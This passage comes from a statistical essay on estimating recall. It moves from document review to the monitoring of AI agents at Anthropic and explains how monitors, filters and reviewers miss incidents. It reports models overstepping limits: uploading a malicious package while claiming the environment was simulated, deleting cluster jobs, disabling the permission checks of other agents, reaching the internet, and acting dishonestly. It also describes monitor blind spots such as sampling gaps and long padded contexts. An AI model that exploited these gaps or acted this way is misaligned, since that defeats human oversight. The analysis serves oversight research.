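To show that recall is at least R, the team has to rule out more than F × (1 − R) / R missed documents. Combining this with the rule of three gives the required sample:

n ≈ 3 × D × R / (F × (1 − R))

| Recall to be shown with 95% confidence | Most documents the search can have missed | Sample needed, with none relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 80% | 250 | 120,000 |
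| 90% | 111 | 270,000 |
| 95% | 52 | 570,000 |

To show 99% recall, the team would have to read about a quarter of the pile. Even a good search may fail these tests. If recall is 95%, so that about 53 relevant documents remain, a sample of 270,000 has a 77% chance of containing at least one of them, and the team would then need a larger sample to show 90% recall.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that a cleverer choice of documents can't avoid the need for a large sample unless the team assumes something about where the missed documents are. Suppose a method for ruling out m or more missed documents must be right 95% of the time wherever they are, and must succeed 95% of the time when there are none. When there are none, it has to read at least 0.9 × D / m rejected documents on average, which is about 80,000 for the 90% row. A simple random sample needs a little over three times as many,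 so there is limited room for improvement.

The audit that Chang and Zhang proposed needed only 192 rejected papers because acceptable papers were common, at nearly one in five. The difficulty comes from rarity, and it affects Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, in the same way when they sample from accepted and rejected items together. They show that the number of labels needed to estimate recall is roughly

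n ≈ recall × (1 − recall) / (w² × prevalence)

where w is the standard error that the team will accept. For a recall of 80% and a standard error of 5 percentage points, the sample has to include about 64 real items. If one item in a thousand is real, that means judging 64,000 items.

### Low elusion is not high recall

A search that finds nothing at all has an elusion equal to the prevalence, because the rejected pile is then the whole collection. When a search rejects nearly everything, as most do,

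recall ≈ 1 − elusion / prevalence

An elusion of 0.5% corresponds to a recall of about 95% if a tenth of the collection is relevant, but only about 50% if a hundredth is.

Computer security is an extreme case. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite a security centre that received at least 24,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were real attacks. A filter that suppressed every alert there would have an elusion of 0.01%, far below any benchmark that lawyers use, and a recall of zero. Security teams suppress alerts by adding exceptions to rules that produce too many false alarms. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 87% of the exceptions in a large public collection of such rules were still in force three years later. Any attacks that those exceptions suppress will go unnoticed unless somebody samples the suppressed events.

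### Reading more where items are likely

Most searchers score each item, and the real items among those rejected probably have higher scores than the rest. Stratified sampling divides the rejected pile into groups, or strata, takes a random sample from each, and adds up the estimates.

Suppose the pile of 10 million documents contains 300 relevant ones, all among the 100,000 with the highest scores. A simple random sample of 6,000 would include only about 60 high-scoring documents, and 84% of the time it would contain nothing relevant. If the team instead randomly samples 3,000 documents from the top 100,000 and 3,000 from the rest, it should find about nine relevant ones. Finding nine would give the correct estimate of 300 missed documents, with a 95% interval of about 140 to 570, and a recall of 77%.

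But stratifying the sample hardly changes the guarantee. The team has read 3,000 of the 9.9 million low-scoring documents and found nothing, so up to 9,900 relevant ones could still be there. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's stratified limit adds up the upper limits for each group, so most of the total comes from the low-scoring group. Stratifying gives a much better estimate if the scores are informative, but proving that they are would require the large sample the team was trying to avoid.

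Importance sampling gives every item its own chance of selection. If item i has a probability qᵢ of being chosen on each of n draws, each real item drawn counts as 1 / (n × qᵢ) items:

missed ≈ sum of 1 / (n × qᵢ) over the real items drawn

An item that was half as likely to be drawn counts twice as much, which keeps the estimate correct on average. *Low-Shot Validation*, discussed below, uses an earlier formula that draws rejected items in proportion to the square root of their estimated chance of being real. An item that seems 100 times less likely to be real is therefore only 10 times less likely to be drawn. In Marchant and Rubinstein's adaptive method, items are judged in batches, and the results of each batch are used to improve the probabilities for drawing the next. The method matched or beat the alternatives in six of seven tests.

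The weights can make estimates unreliable when relevant items have very low scores. In the example above, suppose the team makes half of its 6,000 draws from each group. A relevant document from the high-scoring group counts as 33, and one from the low-scoring group counts as 3,300. Now suppose that 600 relevant documents are in the low-scoring group, perhaps because they are in a language that the search terms didn't cover. True recall is 1,000 out of 1,900, or 53%. About 83% of the time, the sample will contain none of the 600, and the team will still estimate recall at around 77%. The rest of the time, it will usually contain one, and the estimate will drop to about 22%. The estimated number of missed documents is right on average across samples, even though almost every individual estimate is wrong. The usual standard error doesn't reflect this problem, because it is calculated from the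 items that the team happened to draw.

Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, measured how well image classifiers recognise rare categories, and needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods. For the rarest categories, they sampled only from the highest-scoring images, up to a few times the number the classifier had accepted, and widened the range as they went. They acknowledge that this may miss some of the classifier's errors, but found that the estimate's gain in precision far outweighed its small bias. That trade-off is reasonable for comparing classifiers but poor for an audit meant to discover whether the searcher has a blind spot, because the items in a blind spot have low scores. An auditor can use importance sampling for the main estimate and still reserve some labels for a simple random sample of the low-scoring material.

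### When to stop reading

In technology-assisted review, software ranks the documents, people read from the top, and the software uses their decisions to improve the ranking. To decide when to stop, many reviews set a target recall, such as 80%, and check it against a random sample that experts judged at the start. The relevant documents in that sample serve the same purpose as planted items, but there is no risk of them being unrealistic because they are real documents.

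Stopping as soon as the reviewers have found 80% of the relevant documents in the sample is biased towards stopping too early, as Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) show in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*. The reviewers check the recall estimate repeatedly and stop the first time it is high enough, which tends to happen when luck has made it too high. With a target of 50% and ten relevant documents in the sample, the average recall at the stopping point is about 45%, and 62% of reviews stop short of the target.

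Lewis and colleagues fix a stricter stopping point in advance. Suppose the sample contains r relevant documents and the target recall is 80%. When the review reaches exactly 80% recall, the number of those r documents it has found follows a binomial distribution, as if each had an 80% chance of having been found. The rule chooses the smallest number j for which the chance of having found j or more by then is at most 5%. If the reviewers wait until they have found j of the r documents, they can be 95% confident that recall has reached 80%. They can check their progress as often as they like, because j doesn't depend on what they see.

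| Relevant documents in the sample | Number to find before stopping | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

A small sample takes little work to prepare, but reviewers must then keep reading until they have found every relevant document in it, and the last one may be very far down the ranking. In one of Lewis and colleagues' simulations, the worst of 100 reviews took 14 times as much work with a sample of 14 relevant documents as with a sample of 30. For very rare topics, though, preparing the sample becomes the main part of the work. In one category, where 0.24% of the documents were relevant, each relevant document in the sample required reading about 410 irrelevant ones.

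Lawyers often use an elusion test instead. They read until new finds dry up, sample the unread documents, and stop if the sample contains nothing relevant. If it does contain something, they use it to retrain the software, continue, and test again later. A single test of 299 documents has only a 5% chance of passing if 1% of the unread pile is relevant. But if the retraining achieves nothing and the team tests ten times, the chance that at least one test passes is

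1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A team that keeps sampling until a sample comes back clean can't use the rule of three as if it had taken only one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also warn against testing a search on a sample that was used to improve it. A fresh sample solves that problem, but the team still gets repeated chances to pass. It can correct for this by planning ten tests and allowing each a 0.5% chance of error, which raises the sample needed for each test from 299 to 528 documents.

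Some researchers question whether recall is the right target. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) points out that rules that certify recall don't account for the cost of reaching it. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) tested rules that don't use recall at all, on reviews that assess whether a medical test is accurate enough to use. One rule stops when the 95% interval for the test's accuracy no longer includes the threshold for use. For the test's false-positive rate, the rule stopped with 31% of the relevant studies on average and reached the same conclusion as the full evidence 97% of the time. For the share of patients with the disease that a test detects, the figures were 42% and 93%.

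This works because all the studies measure the same thing, so the missing ones would mostly have confirmed the others' findings. A security audit lacks this redundancy, because the 69% of flaws it misses stay unrepaired even if it finds the other 31%.

### When a language model does the screening

Language models now do some of this reading. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on software testing, used one to screen the titles and abstracts of 2,245 papers. The model kept 178 and rejected 2,067. Two of the researchers then independently judged all 178, along with a random 10% of the rejected papers (207), without seeing the model's decisions. They rejected 64 of the 178 and found that one of the 207 should have been kept.

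The researchers report a recall of 99.1% on the papers they checked, which is 114 out of 115. That is correct for those papers, but it isn't the model's recall on the whole collection. They checked every paper the model kept but only one in ten of those it rejected, so the one miss stands for about ten. The estimated recall is

114 / (114 + 10) ≈ 92%

This estimate rests on a single find, so it is very uncertain. The model could have missed as many as 45 papers, so we can be 95% confident only that its recall was at least 72%. Its recall may well have been higher, but showing that would require reading more of the rejected papers.

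### When the judge makes mistakes

So far, we have assumed that whoever judges the sample is always right. When relevant items are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 1% of irrelevant documents as relevant. In the sample of 3,000 documents, none of which is relevant, the judge will mark about 30. Scaling up to all the rejected documents gives an estimate of 100,000 missed documents and a recall of 1%.

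If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct for them. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real items that the judge recognises, and f the false-positive rate, the share of other items that the judge wrongly marks as real. The share of the sample that the judge marks is then

marked = s × e + f × (1 − e)

Solving for the elusion gives

e = (marked − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the judge marks 36 of the 3,000 documents (1.2%) as relevant, with a sensitivity s of 90% and a false-positive rate f of 1%. The corrected elusion is 0.002 / 0.89, or about 0.22%, which implies 22,500 missed documents instead of the 120,000 implied by the uncorrected rate. But the estimate falls to zero if the false-positive rate is 1.2%, and rises to about 45,000 if it is 0.8%. To measure the false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points, the team would have to test the judge on about 38,000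 documents known to be irrelevant.

Having someone else reread the 36 marked documents more carefully is much easier and removes most of the false alarms. It does not catch relevant documents that the judge failed to mark. A judge who has seen hundreds of irrelevant documents in a row may become more likely to overlook a relevant one, as people did when looking for rare tools in pictures. The Broiler Chicken protocol helps with this because reviewers had marked about a sixth of the documents in the mixture as relevant.

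A more serious problem arises if the judge has the same blind spots as the searcher. The auditor in the earlier example finds 90% of a program's 50 easy flaws and 10% of its 50 hard ones, which leaves 5 easy flaws and 45 hard ones. A judge with the same abilities who examines everything the auditor passed over will recognise, on average, 4.5 of the easy flaws and 4.5 of the hard ones, or 9 of the 50 missed.

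| How the team treats the judge's 9 finds | Estimated missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the judge is perfect | 9 | 85% |
| Corrects for a sensitivity of 50%, measured on all kinds of flaws | 18 | 74% |
| Corrects for a sensitivity of 18%, measured on flaws the auditor missed | 50 | 50% (correct) |

The judge recognises half of all flaws but only 18% of those that are left, because the auditor has already removed most of the easy ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a cautious correction, which divides the upper limit on elusion by the judge's lowest sensitivity to any real item. False alarms can't invalidate this limit, since they only make it higher. Here the lowest sensitivity is 10%, so even before allowing for sampling error, the correction gives limits that are correct but not very informative: at most 90 missed flaws and a recall of at least 36%.

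The model that did the search is therefore a poor judge of what it rejected, and a similar model may be little better. A team can check how far to trust a judge by testing it on items the searcher is known to have missed, such as flaws that users reported after an earlier audit. This test won't cover kinds of flaws that nobody has noticed.

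## What can a monitor's recall guarantee about the AI it watches?

Companies that use AI agents on their own systems face all of these problems at once. A monitor reads part of what the agents do, other programs discard most of what it flags, and a person judges the rest. Developers usually publish the monitor's recall on test transcripts. But misconduct can also be missed because the monitor never reads it, or because a program or person wrongly dismisses it after the monitor flags it.

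### Recall from end to end

An incident comes to light only if it happens in activity that the monitor covers, the monitor flags it, the later filters keep it, and the human reviewer recognises it. The rates multiply, as they did for the three steps at which a single searcher loses items:

end-to-end recall = covered × flagged × kept × recognised

Suppose a company monitors 25% of its agents' activity. The monitor flags 90% of the incidents it reads, the filters keep 80% of those flagged, and the reviewer recognises 90% of the incidents that get through the filters. The company learns of 162 out of 1,000 incidents.

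| Stage | Incidents left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 1,000 | |
| In monitored activity | 250 | 750 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 225 | 25 |
| Kept by the filters | 180 | 45 |
| Recognised by the reviewer | 162 | 18 |

End-to-end recall is about 16%, although the monitor's own recall is 90%. A perfect monitor would raise end-to-end recall only to 18%, while doubling the coverage would raise it to 32%.

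The company could measure the whole chain by planting fake incidents in live traffic and counting how many the reviewer reports, provided that nobody in the chain can recognise the plants. If it plants 200 at random, an estimate of 16% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If the company monitors a random sample of traffic and knows what fraction that is, it can cut the margin to about 2 points by planting all 200 in the monitored part and multiplying the share reported by that fraction.

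### What an absence of alerts shows

If the system catches each incident with probability r, it misses one with probability 1 − r. If detections are independent, the chance that it misses all of n incidents is

(1 − r)ⁿ

We call a number of incidents compatible with a monitor's silence, at the 95% level, if the monitor has at least a 5% chance of missing them all. With r at 16.2%, the chance of missing all of 16 incidents is 5.9% and the chance of missing all of 17 is just under 5%, so silence is compatible with at most 16 incidents.

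| End-to-end recall | Chance of missing a single incident | Most incidents compatible with no alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 4 |
| 16.2% | 84% | 16 |
| 5% | 95% | 58 |
| 1% | 99% | 298 |

When recall is low, the limit is close to 3/r, which is the rule of three again.

When a monitor with low recall raises no alerts, that is good evidence against frequent misconduct but weak evidence against one or two incidents. Suppose we initially think an agent is equally likely to have committed no incidents or five. After a period without alerts, the chance that it committed five falls from 50% to 29% with 16.2% recall, and to about one in 100,000 with 90% recall. If the possibilities were instead none and fifty, even a monitor with 16.2% recall would nearly rule out fifty, because it would miss all of them only about once in 7,000 times.

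### When the incidents are all of one kind

The formula assumes that the monitor has an independent chance of detecting each incident. But an agent may repeat one kind of misconduct, and if the monitor can't detect that kind, repetition doesn't make the agent more likely to be caught.

Suppose two monitors each have an average recall of 90%. The first has a 90% chance of catching each incident, independently of the others. The second always catches nine of ten kinds of misconduct and never catches the other. The agent is prone to one of the ten kinds, all equally likely, but we don't know which. If it commits two incidents, the first monitor has a 1% chance of missing both, and the second has a 10% chance. For the second monitor, the chance of missing everything would still be 10% with a million incidents, so when it reports nothing, we can't put any upper limit on the number of incidents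 at the 95% confidence level.

Gaps in coverage can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risks from its model Claude Mythos Preview, acknowledges that the company's monitoring leaves out some agent activity in ways that a model could in principle predict. It argues that the model is unlikely to exploit this, so the gap is probably more like a fixed reduction in recall. That would be right if incidents were spread evenly over the traffic, but they can cluster in a gap without any model knowing about it. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating that month happened in a type of traffic that it sampled at 0.2%. If nine in ten incidents occur in traffic with 0.2% coverage and the rest in traffic with 25%, the coverage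 that matters is

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 25% ≈ 2.7%

A monitor can also consistently miss bad behavior that is accompanied by a certain line of reasoning. Anthropic tested new offline monitors, which read transcripts after the event, on the incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during security tests. The monitors would have caught every incident except the one Anthropic found most concerning, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model repeatedly said in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. If the model had done the same thing five times with the same reasoning, the monitor would probably have missed it all five times.

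Anthropic argues that its monitoring would probably reveal a model that was attempting sabotage, because a model that attacked at all would probably do so more than once, unless the first attack changed its weights or prompts in a way that discouraged more attacks. Suppose a model has n good opportunities to attack and independently takes each with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when p = 1/n, and even then it is only about 37% when n is large, which leaves about a 63% chance that the model attacks either never or at least twice.

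The arithmetic is correct, but the 63% is a share of all models, including those that never attack. Of the models that attack at least once at that rate, only 42% attack again.

| Average number of attacks per model | Never attacks | Attacks once | Attacks at least twice | Share of attackers that attack again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

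Anthropic's conclusion therefore holds for a model that attacks readily but not for one that rarely does. With an end-to-end recall of 16.2%, a second attack raises the chance of catching at least one to only 30%, even if the detections are independent.

### Recall per action and recall per episode

Recall also depends on what counts as an incident. An agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, and a monitor's recall on single actions can differ greatly from its recall on whole episodes.

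*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) works out how false alarms add up over a task. If a harmless task gives a monitor ten chances to raise an alarm, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the rate per task is 40% if the chances are independent. Without that assumption, it could be from 5% to 50%. The same reasoning applies to recall. If an episode contains ten harmful actions and the monitor flags 20% of such actions, it will flag at least one of the ten 89% of the time if its errors are independent, but only 20% of the time if it judges all ten alike.

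Sampling complicates this further. Anthropic's main monitor reads the conversation leading up to each exchange it samples, so it gets another chance to see an action every time it samples a later exchange. If it samples a share q of exchanges, and k more follow the harmful action, the chance that it reads the action is

1 − (1 − q)^(k+1)

| Exchanges after the harmful action | Chance of reading it if q = 25% | Chance of reading it if q = 0.2% |
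|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 94% | 2% |
| 99 | Nearly 100% | 18% |

With a 25% sampling rate, the monitor therefore has a much higher than 25% chance of reviewing an action early in a long task, but only a 25% chance of reviewing the last action.

Giving a monitor more of the conversation to read can lower its recall, because it has to find the harmful part in a longer text. In Anthropic's tests on a set of difficult cases, the monitor flagged 87% of the transcripts. This fell to 63% when the testers added 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of harmless material at the front, and to 32% when they added another 200,000 at the end. Anthropic considers the last test less like its real set-up, where the monitor runs many times over one transcript. On Anthropic's own evaluation set, the monitor still flagged 87% with 400,000 harmless tokens at the front, and recall was no lower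 than with 200,000.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a monitor for its coding agent, Claude Code. The monitor covered more than 90% of employees and ran on at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for them. It flagged about 10,000 items a week. A second model removed common false alarms, a third summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

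By April, there were two monitors. The first read only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and the second also read the conversation so far. The sampling rates in the April document match those ai.rud.is lists from the August risk report.

| Traffic inside Anthropic | Monitor | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Output with reasoning, from the most common agent programs | First | All |
| Other output with reasoning and signs of tool use | First | 5% |
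| Consequential actions from the most common agent programs | Second | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Second | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Second | 0.02% |

The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags. The rates apply to most internal users. In April, the system excluded reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and most evaluations, where Anthropic uses other checks. At the end of August, Anthropic reported that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents.

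Recall looks high on synthetic transcripts, which people or models write to imitate misconduct. The February monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic episodes of subtle attacks. The first April monitor caught 72% of the synthetic passages of reasoning it was tested on, and the second caught 100% of a set of synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour. However, the second flagged only five of seven real transcripts that Anthropic had set aside as reckless or risky. Seven cases are too few to measure recall reliably (the 95% interval runs from 29% to 96%), but the lower score suggests that synthetic transcripts may be easier to catch.

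The recall of the later stages is much less certain. As of February, Anthropic had not evaluated the filter that removes false alarms. In April, it mixed five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the filters behind the second monitor let four of them through. That gives an estimated recall of 80%, with a 95% interval of 28% to 99%. These filters discard 95% of what the monitor flags, so their recall matters a good deal. Anthropic did not test the filters behind the first monitor in this way, and it often changes filters without measuring the effect on recall.

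Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the filters didn't pass them on, probably because the filters focus on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour.

There is no figure for how often the human reviewer, the last step in the chain, recognises an incident. The closest evidence concerns employees who approve an agent's commands before they run. Anthropic found this check weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, and it suspects that people grow careless because nearly every command is harmless. The researchers who review flagged transcripts probably do better, because they are specialists and a larger share of what they see is suspicious.

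The share of harmful actions that reach the reviewer varies too much for one average to describe every case. When an agent's only harmful action comes at the very end of a transcript and its written reasoning shows no sign of it, the second monitor has a 25% chance of reading the action. If the monitor flags 90% of the such actions it reads and the filters keep 80% of those flags, 18% of these actions reach the reviewer. In traffic that the monitor samples at 0.2%, the share is about 0.14%. For an early action in a long transcript, it could be above 70%.

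An outsider who wants to check a developer's monitoring therefore needs to know the share of activity monitored in each kind of deployment, the share of synthetic incidents that reach a human, and the share of those that the human escalates. The synthetic incidents have to resemble real ones, or the last two numbers mean little. The outsider also needs to know how long detection takes, because late detection does less to limit the damage. If a system finds six of ten incidents within a day and three more after six months, its recall is 60% after a day and 90% after six months.

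Outside checks have been limited so far. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of the August report on misaligned models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and say they worked only from the report itself. That allows a reviewer to check whether the argument follows from the published rates, but not whether the rates are right. METR has since agreed to investigate the cybersecurity incidents with much wider access, including to transcripts and employees.

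### Searching again after a failure

A company that discovers a safeguard was off can search its records. Anthropic did this after learning that its biological-weapons filters had not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models to produce feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted eleven months and covered about 50,000 people. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped the logging of what they would have flagged.

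Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

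The search covered every conversation, but that doesn't tell us its recall. If Claude Sonnet 5 recognises half of the dangerous conversations, it could find none even if there were four. A random sample of the unflagged conversations would have to be impractically large to settle the matter. By the rule of three, finding no dangerous conversations in a sample of 3,000 would still allow for as many as 133,000 among all the unflagged ones.

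The red-teaming conversations allow an easier test. They contain real attempts to get dangerous answers, in the same collection and format as everything else, and the search flagged 378 of them. If Anthropic has a list of all the attempts that should have counted as high risk, the share of them that the search flagged is an estimate of recall, and nobody needs to plant anything. The estimate might be too high, because a red-teamer has less reason than a criminal to disguise a question.

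Anthropic's main reassurance, as ai.rud.is summarises it, is that AI would be of real help in making a biological weapon only over weeks of repeated use. This doesn't depend on recall per conversation. If the search recognises only 20% of such conversations, and catches or misses each one independently, it has a 99% chance of flagging at least one of twenty held by the same person. Someone who kept using one harmless-sounding way to ask would be much harder to catch.

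A search can lose an item before anyone looks at it, as happened in Anthropic's search for models that had reached the real internet. The company's first review, in July, found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a letter whether the company could now affirm that these were the only ones. There had been another incident, in January. Anthropic had used an AI agent to work out which transcripts might involve internet access, and the agent missed a set that included this incident. Staff came across the set in August while assembling material for METR.

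The wider search of 481 million transcripts had two stages. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. Finding all four is a small test of recall, which shows with 95% confidence that the search catches at least 47% of incidents like them. If recall is 47%, the search could have missed four more incidents and still found no new ones. The test also favors the search, because the people who designed it already knew what those four incidents looked like.

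Another incident was discovered only because of the damage it did. According to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use was not covered by the monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

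These cases prove that misses happen, but we can't tell from them how often. Incidents that surface by accident tend to be the ones that break something or leave obvious traces. An agent that quietly copied a file would be less likely to be noticed this way. We also don't know the total number of incidents. Ten late discoveries could mean that monitoring is poor, or that a company looks unusually hard and publishes what it finds.

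### Guarantees on missed detections

Developers can choose a monitor's threshold to give a statistical guarantee on its miss rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple monitor of this kind. A second model gives each step of an output a safety score, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below the threshold. It misses an unsafe output if no score falls below the threshold. A higher threshold therefore means fewer misses and more false alarms.

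To set the threshold, the company needs a calibration set that includes n outputs already known to be unsafe. If it will accept a miss rate of ε, it chooses the lowest threshold at which

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 99 unsafe outputs and a target of 5%, the monitor may miss at most four. If the next unsafe output comes from the same source and is shuffled in with these 99, it is equally likely to be any of the 100. The limit of four allows for five misses among the 100, counting the new output as one, so its chance of being missed is at most 5%. With fewer than 19 unsafe outputs, no threshold meets the 5% target, because counting the new output as a miss puts the rate above 5% even if the monitor missed none of the others.

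This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a company might have drawn. The company has only one, which may by chance make the monitor look better than it is. Schirmer and colleagues also give a stricter version that puts an upper confidence limit on the miss rate. Like a test with planted errors, this version requires the monitor to catch every one of at least 299 unsafe outputs to establish a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

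They tested the guarantee on mathematics problems, where "unsafe" meant a wrong answer, and the miss rate stayed at the guaranteed level. When they required few misses, the rate of false alarms was high. That rate was higher for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than for a weaker model that solved 26%. In a related test on the weaker model, the monitor caught more than 90% of the wrong answers when it was allowed to flag about 30% of the right ones. With the model's own confidence in place of a separate checker's scores, it caught only about half of the wrong answers at the same rate of false alarms.

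If a company had a million agent transcripts a week and ten of them contained misconduct, a monitor with the same trade-off would find nine of the ten but also flag 300,000 harmless transcripts. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 a week. The monitor's recall guarantee would hold, but the filters needed to cut the flagged transcripts to a readable number could discard most of the misconduct it had found.

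A monitor that ranks cases well still faces this trade-off. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor that reads an agent's internal activity ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones about 92% of the time. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, though Gao had required at least 40 such cases for a firm conclusion. Thresholds set for 10% false alarms gave 19% to 20% on new cases, so calibration can fail to carry over even within one benchmark.

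The guarantee on misses depends on the same kind of transfer. Future incidents have to come from the same source as the calibration set, which for most companies means a collection of synthetic transcripts and past incidents that somebody noticed. A new model may misbehave in new ways. Suppose the guarantee holds for 80% of next year's incidents, but the monitor misses 60% of the rest. The overall miss rate is then

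0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%

or about three times the promised level. As with planted errors, more data of the same kinds would not help.

The guarantee also covers only one stage. In the example at the start of this section, replacing the monitor's 90% recall with a guaranteed 95% would raise the end-to-end figure from 16.2% to 17.1%.

### Is imperfect monitoring worth having?

Anthropic defends its monitoring partly by pointing to results. In the spring, the system found several of the most important dangerous actions that Claude Mythos Preview had taken inside the company, and several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. After one such find, staff can search for similar cases, repair a training environment or add a block. Even a system that finds only one incident in six will reveal a common problem fairly soon, and the company can then correct the cause of the other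 five as well.

Monitoring may also deter misconduct. A contractor who knows that the company reads one conversation in six has good reason not to ask about weapons. It is less clear that monitoring deters models. Deterrence depends on the risk of discovery an agent expects, not the true risk, so a higher chance of being caught won't deter a model that isn't considering it. In the four security-test incidents, Anthropic found models pursuing their tasks recklessly, with no attempt to conceal anything.

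A monitor whose recall is unknown can still help compare models. If it finds half as many incidents per million transcripts with a new model as with the old one, the true rate has probably fallen by about half, as long as the monitor catches the same share of both models' incidents. But it may catch a smaller share of a more capable model's incidents, because such a model may give more persuasive reasons for what it does, as Claude Mythos 5 did.

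None of this is enough to estimate how many incidents took place. If end-to-end recall could be anything from 0 to 100%, a monitor that raised no alerts could have missed any number of incidents, and so could one that found three. A claim such as "fewer than five serious incidents this year" needs a lower limit on recall for that kind of incident, across all the traffic where it could occur, and no developer has published one.

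Anthropic states its conclusions mostly in words. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from known kinds of misalignment is "likely to be mitigated". A verbal conclusion is more honest than an invented percentage, but it can also be wrong. In February, Anthropic rated the biological and chemical weapons risk from its models as very low, without knowing that the contractors' filters were off. It has since changed that rating to low. It also now thinks other gaps of this sort are more likely, The Next Web reports.

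I think both sides are right, but about different claims. Monitoring with a recall of 16% gives good evidence against widespread misconduct of the kinds it can detect, and that alone makes it well worth doing. It gives very poor evidence that a particular disaster won't happen, because it has an 84% chance of missing a single incident. An offline monitor also detects an incident only after it has happened. Anthropic therefore counts this monitoring as a significant defence only against threats from which it can recover.
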